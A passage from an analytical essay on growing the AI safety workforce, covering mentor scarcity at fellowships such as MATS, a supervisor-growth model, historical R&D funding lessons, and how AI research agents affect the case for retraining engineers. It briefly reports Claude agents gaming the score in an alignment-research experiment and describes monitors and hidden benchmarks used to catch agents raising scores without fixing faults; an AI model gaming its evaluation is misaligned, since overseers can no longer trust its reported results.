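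Some of the 87 would presumably have been poor supervisors. MATS asked 12 people with experience in the field to rate the applicants, and most applications got at least three ratings. It generally accepted those who averaged 7 out of 10 or more, plus some who scored between 5 and 7, to widen the range of research. But it chose these cut-offs partly to get 80 fellows. With a larger budget, it could have accepted more applicants who scored between 5 and 7, and nobody knows how much worse the fellows they supervised would have done.

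A year earlier, money was an acknowledged limit. MATS couldn't afford all the fellows its mentors wanted in winter 2023–24, and it had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more people in a cohort of 63. The cut was reasonable because most alumni said they would have come for less. But it probably deterred people with high salaries more than students, and alumni surveys can't include anyone who stayed away because of the pay.

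Mentoring also takes time from research. Fellows in that programme reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, and a median of two. At three hours each, a mentor with three fellows would spend nine hours a week on them, nearly a quarter of a 40-hour week, though group meetings would reduce this. In total, 95% of mentors said that time for one more fellow would come out of their own projects. Mentors recover some of that time, since they also listed progress on those projects among the benefits of mentoring.

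These figures don't necessarily contradict what employers told Teichman. A researcher may be willing to supervise someone for ten weeks while MATS pays the stipend, provides the office and helps to manage the project. Hiring the same person would mean supervising them for years and taking responsibility for their salary. Supervision is therefore probably scarcer for junior jobs than for fellowships, and a programme can find a good mentor for every fellow and still produce more graduates than employers will hire.

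### More fellows than jobs

*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* estimates that research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. The essay announced a new programme from Constellation and Kairos, an organisation that supports university AI safety groups. The estimate is a projection for 20 named fellowships, based on public and private information and a trend from data up to late 2024. These fellowships include policy fellowships and part-time programmes such as AI Safety Camp, as well as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The total may count some people twice, since about a fifth of the alumni in Clay's LinkedIn review had done more than one fellowship.

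Even allowing for this, the number is very large for a technical field of about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025. If 80% of 2,000 fellows stayed in AI safety, as Clay found for alumni of nine fellowships, the technical field would have to more than triple in a year to employ the additional 1,600 people. The essay's estimate of the number of researchers is much higher, at a few thousand, apparently because it includes policy as well as technical work. Even a field of 3,000 researchers would have to grow by 53%. Either the field is growing much faster than any headcount has shown, or the 80% doesn't hold for the larger and easier programmes. People who stay in the field also don't always have jobs.

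Vacancy data point to the same gap. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses the AI safety and security jobs posted on the 80,000 Hours job board in the three years to March 2026. The board tagged 43% of them, or about 520 a year, as needing research skills. If 2026 matched that average, there would be four or five fellows for every research posting, before counting other applicants.

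That ratio is only a rough guide. Employers fill many posts without advertising, particularly senior ones, and a single advertisement can cover several hires. Some postings are repeats or general invitations to express interest. A three-year average will also be too low if hiring has been speeding up. A count of the people safety organisations hired in 2026 would be far more useful than either number in the ratio, but none seems to have been published.

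*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* reports that research jobs often draw dozens of qualified applicants, whereas jobs in programme management or operations draw hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the main requirements. The essay, based partly on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, concludes that extra researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%. The organisations behind it were recruiting for a programme for non-researchers at the time, so they had a reason to stress the shortage of generalists.

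Barnes thinks METR could grow many times over if it could find the people. That is compatible with the account above if METR wants experience that most fellows lack. An engineer who retrains and then applies for junior research roles would face the most competition.

Some engineers could avoid that queue by using more of their existing expertise. Of the 645 postings at AI companies, 49% listed information security and 37% listed research. Across the whole job board, about 10% of postings combined research with software engineering, and 5% combined research with information security. A security engineer who learned enough about language models to test how an AI agent might escape its restrictions would face less competition than a generalist programmer and need less supervision on the security half of the job.

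### Money, grant reviewers and computing power

Donors can provide money faster than organisations can train supervisors, but there are few grantmakers to decide who gets it. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 people were making AI safety grants in 2026. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or several million each on average. He said they often leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time. This limits new organisations and independent researchers most, since a laboratory inside a large company doesn't have to wait for a grant.

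Reviewing capacity can grow quickly, at least from a low base. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team recently tripled in a year. However, the people best able to judge research proposals are often the senior researchers whom employers want as supervisors, so moving them to funders eases the shortage of grantmakers but worsens the shortage of supervisors.

Computing power seems to limit which projects newcomers can do more than how many newcomers the field can absorb. MATS reimburses its fellows' computing costs, and its research managers ask about computing needs each week. Nanda has pointed out that many interpretability experiments are cheap to run. Employers recommended giving fellows access to shared computing clusters, but mainly so that they could practise working together on large codebases. Research on the biggest models is different, because outsiders can't train those models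 with any amount of money a fellowship could afford.

### How fast can the number of supervisors grow?

New supervisors come mostly from earlier newcomers, so supervision can grow in the way that savings earn compound interest. A simple model shows how fast. Each supervisor guides *m* newcomers at a time, each newcomer takes *T* years to finish training, and a share *p* of those who finish become supervisors. Before anyone leaves, the number of supervisors grows each year by:

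growth rate = *p* × *m* ÷ *T*

If 100 supervisors each train two newcomers at a time (*m* = 2) and training lasts three years (*T* = 3), about 67 of the 200 newcomers finish each year. If a quarter of those become supervisors (*p* = 0.25), the field gains about 17 supervisors a year. The number of supervisors then grows 17% a year and doubles in about four years. If training took 18 months instead, the number would grow 33% a year and double in about two years.

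These inputs are illustrative, and no one has measured them for alignment. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme told MATS that 16% of the 56 fellows they assessed could found a new safety research organisation. This is the most relevant evidence on *p*, but it is weak because it is a forecast of ability and because running an organisation isn't the same as supervising well.

Supervisors also leave, retire or go back to their own research, which slows growth more than one might expect. The table shows what happens if 10% stop supervising each year.

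| Case | *m* | *p* | *T* | Growth before departures | Growth if 10% leave | Doubling time if 10% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.25 | 3 years | 17% | 7% | 10 years |
| Faster training | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 years | 33% | 23% | 3 years |
| More become supervisors | 2 | 0.50 | 3 years | 33% | 23% | 3 years |
| Larger groups | 4 | 0.25 | 3 years | 33% | 23% | 3 years |
| Larger groups, weaker training | 4 | 0.125 | 3 years | 17% | 7% | 10 years |

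The case for recruiting people in mid-career depends on the second and third rows. Someone who has led an engineering team already knows how to plan work, give feedback and notice when a colleague is stuck, so they might become a supervisor sooner, or be more likely to become one at all, though nobody has measured either effect. But supervising research also requires research taste, which engineers may take as long as anyone else to develop. Engineers can also return to better-paid jobs more easily than people who have only worked in alignment, which would raise the rate of departures.

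A professor of computer science who has already supervised twenty doctoral students is a more promising case. They might need only a few months to learn which alignment questions matter before taking on students. In the model, this is equivalent to adding supervisors from outside, which has an immediate effect. If 15 such professors a year joined a field with 100 supervisors, they would add almost as many supervisors as training newcomers does in the starting case. Persuading them could be expensive, though, judging by Myers's estimates of what it takes to change an established scientist's direction.

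In the model, hiring faster than the field produces supervisors also leaves each supervisor responsible for more people. Suppose total headcount grows by 26% a year, as it may have done recently in alignment, while the number of supervisors grows by 17%. After three years, each supervisor has about a quarter more people. The extra juniors may still do useful work, but they get less attention, and fewer of them may learn enough to supervise others.

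### When other sciences grew quickly

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. Universities expanded and hired many young scientists, often with short-term funding. When the growth ended, a larger pool of researchers had to compete for limited grants and jobs. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen treated the episode as a warning about raising research budgets quickly.

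The number of newcomers a field needs depends on its growth rate as well as its size. A field with 1,000 posts that loses 50 people and grows by 20% in a year needs 250 newcomers. If it stops growing, it needs only 50, even though its budget hasn't fallen. Training programmes built for 250 will then produce five times as many people as there are openings.

Alignment programmes could respond faster than American universities did, because a fellowship lasts a few months and a doctorate takes years. But a sudden stop would be hard on anyone who had left a senior job to take part. Programmes that recruit such people would do well to tell them how many of the last cohort are still looking for work.

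A sudden increase in funding can also go into higher pay. Salaries make up most spending on research and development, so if the number of scientists can't rise quickly, employers with more money bid against each other for the same people. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data and found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that ignore this effect may overstate the benefit of such spending by 30 to 50%.

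For example, a budget of $10 million covers 50 researchers at $200,000 each. If the budget doubles and pay rises to $250,000, it covers 80, so headcount rises by only 60%. If the additional 30 people came from another organisation in the same field, the field has not grown.

According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on Goolsbee's work, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers had little to do with defence and didn't get the same pay increases. That makes defence spending a more convincing explanation for the rise in scientific pay in those years, though it might have had other causes.

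More funding can do more than raise pay, because the supply of researchers can grow over time. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined all the major post-war changes in research funding at five American agencies and found that more money for non-defence research led to more innovation and to higher business productivity in the long run. Goolsbee's result is about pay and was clearest for defence, so both studies can be right.

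Senior alignment researchers probably resemble Goolsbee's case, since their number can't grow much in a year or two. METR's high advertised salaries are consistent with that, although AI companies would pay such people well anyway. Research engineers should be easier to find, because many programmers can learn the tools in weeks. Retraining is useful partly because it enlarges the supply, so more of each donation pays for additional people. It would ease the shortage of supervisors only after some of the engineers had become good enough to supervise.

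Another natural experiment shows how much the quality of supervision can matter. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities. Some mathematics departments lost several of their best professors and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their doctoral students. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared how the students fared. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points.

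The students in that study were young and spent years in their departments, so the effect on an experienced engineer in a ten-week fellowship could be much smaller. The result is still a reason not to expand a programme by accepting any willing mentor. In the growth model, weaker supervision would lower *p*, which can cancel the benefit of supervising more people, as the last row of the table shows.

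### Stretching the supervision there is

Research managers can take over some of a mentor's work. MATS first tried this in autumn 2023 with fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. A staff member met each fellow every week, asked about progress, obstacles and computing needs, and sent Perez a summary. Perez told MATS that the summaries provided "almost all of the value" of one-to-one check-ins, and MATS extended the system to the next cohort.

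In that cohort, the median mentor said that research management let them get 10% more done and gave them four extra productive hours. If the four hours are a total for the ten-week programme, the saving was modest, at about 7% of the 60 hours a mentor would have spent on three fellows at two hours each per week. The median fellow also reported getting 10% more done, less than the 18% in MATS's other estimate. Both the mentors' and the fellows' figures are opinions, and they had no cohort without managers to compare against.

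Research managers are in short supply too, but outsiders may be able to do the job. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd, recommends the role to project managers, people managers and executive coaches. It attributes the shortage partly to the tendency of people who care about AI safety to want to do research themselves. CBAI, which runs research fellowships in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has invited applications from people with backgrounds in teaching, research coordination and programme management.

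Some people who hire for these posts think a strong project manager without research experience would struggle, while others believe a senior professional can pick up the context in weeks. Nobody has compared managers with and without research experience. A mid-career engineer who has led teams could still make better use of their experience in this job than by starting again as a junior researcher. An engineering manager also has technical knowledge that an executive coach may lack.

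Groups let one supervisor reach more people. In *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a former research manager describes a typical arrangement where one manager oversees five groups, each with a mentor and three or four newcomers, for a total of 15 to 20 newcomers. If MATS fellows' own estimates are right, a manager with six fellows adds roughly one extra fellow's output. A manager with 15 newcomers would add the same amount if each got about 7% more done (1 ÷ 15), so giving each newcomer less support could still produce as much per manager.

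MATS has moved towards larger groups. In summer 2024 the median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow, and in the following winter with two. MATS reports these numbers without comparing how fellows in small and large groups did. A programme could test the effect of group size by recruiting mentors willing to take either two or four fellows, assigning the number by lottery, and having outsiders grade the projects. Larger groups might suit experienced engineers particularly well, because they can help each other with code and save the mentor's time for questions about research.

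New organisations create jobs, and their founders become supervisors sooner than they would elsewhere. The best evidence that this can happen on a useful scale is that about 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded a safety organisation. But a new organisation needs at least one person with a sound research agenda, as well as someone who can run it. 80,000 Hours reports a shortage of executives and suggests that someone who has managed and expanded a team of 30 or more could make a big difference, even with little direct AI experience.

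The Generator Residency, which Constellation and Kairos announced, is meant to supply some of these people. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes its first cohort, which spent three months in Berkeley in 2026. Some residents worked as chiefs of staff at new and growing organisations. Two others ran a three-day workshop to help experienced professionals explore a move into AI safety. The programme aimed to place most job-seeking residents within twelve months of finishing in August, so it is too early to judge it by that goal.

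Larger teams at AI companies are the remaining option. Farquhar and Shah's *We're hiring! (July 2026)* advertised several jobs on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, for people who lean towards either engineering or science. A big team can spread supervision across more senior staff, and it already has computing power and engineers who maintain the shared software.

Such teams may even have supervision to spare. Some of the larger organisations in MATS's interviews clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. A single management decision could change those limits, whereas doubling the number of supervisors takes years even in the growth model's faster cases.

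## How do AI systems that do research work change the need for retrained engineers?

AI agents can now write the code and run the experiments that used to fill most of a new research engineer's day. They are much worse at deciding what to test and judging whether a result means anything. An engineer who retrains now needs to learn these skills quickly, because the agents improve a great deal in the time a career change takes.

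### What agents can do in late 2026

METR tracks this progress by timing people on tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. An agent with that time horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person more than three working days.

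METR also tested judgement by asking models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so nobody can say how fast the improvement will continue. But designing evaluations is a typical alignment project, so this small test is more relevant to retraining than the 27-hour figure.

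Agents also do worse on the work that researchers give them than on METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% time horizon of about three hours or a little less, roughly a tenth of METR's best figure. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models (inference).

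Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at a stricter standard, an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than the one on Google's. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, a gap of that size is a good reason not to treat 27 hours as the length of job an agent can do unsupervised.

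The agents have still changed how researchers work. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In January, the median researcher had used them only modestly. People still set the priorities, judge the results and often have to step in during a task. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

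METR estimated that model capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

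### Agents that do alignment research

The most direct evidence on alignment comes from an August 2026 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model. The agents shared their results and code.

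The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap to 1.0 (0.3 ÷ 0.6). The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve all of them. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gets 0.4 (√(0.8 × 0.2)), while one that closes half of each gets 0.5.

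An agent could raise such a score without fixing the fault, so Chen and colleagues added safeguards. The agents never saw the test questions. An AI monitor checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, and the scoring program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents. On all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

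For comparison, 28 people proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had published on at least one of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see an idea's score and try again, while the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it was partly luck. The agents were much cheaper, though, at about $4 an hour each in model use, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher. Five agents could run for the full 48 hours for about $960, before the cost of training and scoring the models, while a researcher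 earned $1,200 for eight hours.

Another result gives more reason to doubt that human judgement will keep its value. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When the goal was already expressed as a number, an experienced researcher's opinion about which method to try produced no detectable improvement.

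People still chose the faults and decided how to measure them. Those choices mattered, because agents that worked on a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalise. Anthropic adds that the audits used to check the results are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

Agents can also learn to exploit a poor measure. In an earlier experiment, from April 2026, Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap on another alignment problem, far more than human researchers did. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, they also found ways to game the score. After that work, Anthropic suggested that agents take on well-specified problems, the kind newcomers have usually started with, so that people have more time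 for vaguer and riskier ones.

### What happens to a newcomer's first job

Ethan Perez's breakdown of a research project shows why help with coding is losing value. Suppose implementation and experiments take four months of a six-month project, and agents make that part ten times faster without changing the rest.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | 1 month | 1 month |
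| Implementation and experiments | 4 months | 0.4 months |
| Final runs and paper | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Saved by an engineer who halves the implementation time | 2 months | About 6 days |

The engineer's same skill now saves the project six days instead of two months. Someone who could cut the month spent choosing an idea to two weeks would save more than twice as much. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, and experiments that need scarce computing power won't speed up that much however fast the code gets written. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

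Answering a question about his interviews for MATS, Teichman wrote that the labs still wanted "iterators", the fast experimenters whom most teams hire. He added that the labs admitted AI would largely replace those skills within a few years, and that they were starting to look for iterators with exceptional research taste.

Faster experiments could also increase the demand for people. If a project takes less than half the time, a team can attempt more than twice as many, and each one needs somebody to choose the question and check the answer. The field has far more ideas than researchers, so it is unlikely to run out of projects soon. It is less certain that a former software engineer could lead one.

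### Are experienced engineers better placed?

MATS's interviewees thought senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than junior ones. A senior engineer notices when an agent has designed something badly and tells it what to change. Junior engineers often accept what the agent produces and end up with tangled code that someone has to rewrite. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They expected more demand for research taste, strategic judgement, work with people, and the ability to direct AI systems.

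These are managers' impressions from late 2025, and METR's measure has doubled about three and a half times since then. MATS hasn't formally checked the forecasts in its 2024 report against what happened, but Teichman thinks their direction was right.

Payroll data from ordinary jobs give the claim some support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After generative AI came into wide use, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison allowed for changes that affected whole firms, such as a general hiring freeze, but firms may have had other reasons to stop hiring beginners in particular. Humlum and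 Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in eleven Danish occupations up to 2024. Both studies mostly cover a period before agents could do days of work.

Even if AI does favour experience, a 40-year-old engineer who moves into alignment has experience in software, not research. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method has cut a model's deceptive answers from 30% to 12%. A good engineer would check that the code does what the agent claims, that the two models faced the same questions, and that the agent hadn't dropped the runs that crashed. The result could pass all these checks and still be worthless if the model had learned to say "I don't know" to everything, which an experienced researcher would probably look for first.

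Engineers can learn such checks, and years of reviewing other people's code prepare them well to distrust an agent's work. Writing down what would count as deception before anyone runs an experiment is less like their past work. They will therefore probably be useful for checking agents' experiments well before they can judge well which experiments to run.

### Learning with an agent's help

Agents could shorten the training itself. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Colleagues say agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. An engineer on a Saturday course could get the same help at any hour, without taking up a scarce supervisor's time.

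People may learn less this way, however. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. That half averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill someone checking an agent's code needs most. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been keener to learn.

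That trial covers one short session and a programming tool. AI agents could affect research taste differently, because people develop it by seeing the results of their choices. If agents cut a ten-week project to four weeks, an engineer would see how 13 projects turned out each year instead of five. The engineer would still have to predict each result and work out why the prediction failed, which is easy to skip when an agent has already written a plausible summary.

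A training programme could test this cheaply by giving newcomers a set of finished experiments, some with a planted flaw, and asking which results they believe. Half the newcomers would have spent the previous month running a few experiments by hand, and the other half running many with agents. If the agent group found more of the flaws, programmes should teach with agents from the first week. If it found fewer, a few weeks of working by hand first would be worth the delay.

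### An 18-month transition that starts today

An engineer who begins a transition in December 2026 and spends 18 months on courses, a fellowship and further supervised research will finish in June 2028. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period, from 27 hours to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. An agent would then have an even chance of completing a task that would take a person longer than a MATS fellowship.

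The answer depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Doublings | Task length in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 5.0 | 864 hours (5 months of work) |
| Doubling time 10% longer | 4.5 | 630 hours (16 weeks) |
| Doubling every 7 months, roughly the pace of 2019–2025 | 2.6 | 160 hours (4 weeks) |
| OpenAI's real tasks at 80% success, starting from 16 minutes | 5.0 | 8.5 hours (1 day) |

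The 10% is a reasonable allowance for measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But at this pace, an error of that size shifts when agents reach any given level by only about four months.

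A change in the trend would make a bigger difference. Fithian (2026) showed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks that take people hundreds of hours may bring difficulties of their own, and METR has little data on them.

The last row starts from Faisal's report of Naam's estimate for OpenAI. The row is generous, because Naam found that the time horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Agents might therefore still need close supervision on a day's work when the engineer finishes retraining.

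AI progress has been hard to forecast even a year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecast already seemed much too conservative. But METR's figure in November was 27 hours, so the forecast may have been close, though the November tasks were harder and the comparison is therefore inexact.

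On one reading of the example, 18 months is too long. By mid-2028, an agent might do the work the engineer had spent a year learning to do, for a few thousand dollars. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, three months before this engineer would finish. A funder who expected OpenAI to meet that target might prefer to spend the money on computing power or on giving existing researchers more agents.

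The same numbers could also support the case for retraining. If each researcher directs dozens of agents, the field will produce far more results than its present staff can check, and an unreliable result about whether a model is safe could do real harm. People who can tell a sound experiment from a flawed one would then be more valuable in 2028 than they are now. The engineer would also contribute during much of the 18 months, since most of that time is supervised research.

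Chen's experiment shows that the first reading is already close to the truth for well-specified problems with a trustworthy score. The second is more convincing when success is hard to measure, but it depends on engineers acquiring judgement that models still lack before models acquire it too. Opus 5.5's rating suggests that models may do so soon.

Shorter training looks better on either reading. An engineer who needs about two months of full-time study before applying for research engineering jobs faces roughly half a doubling in that time. They would do well to spend much more of it checking agents' experiments, including ones that contain mistakes, than writing code that an agent could write.
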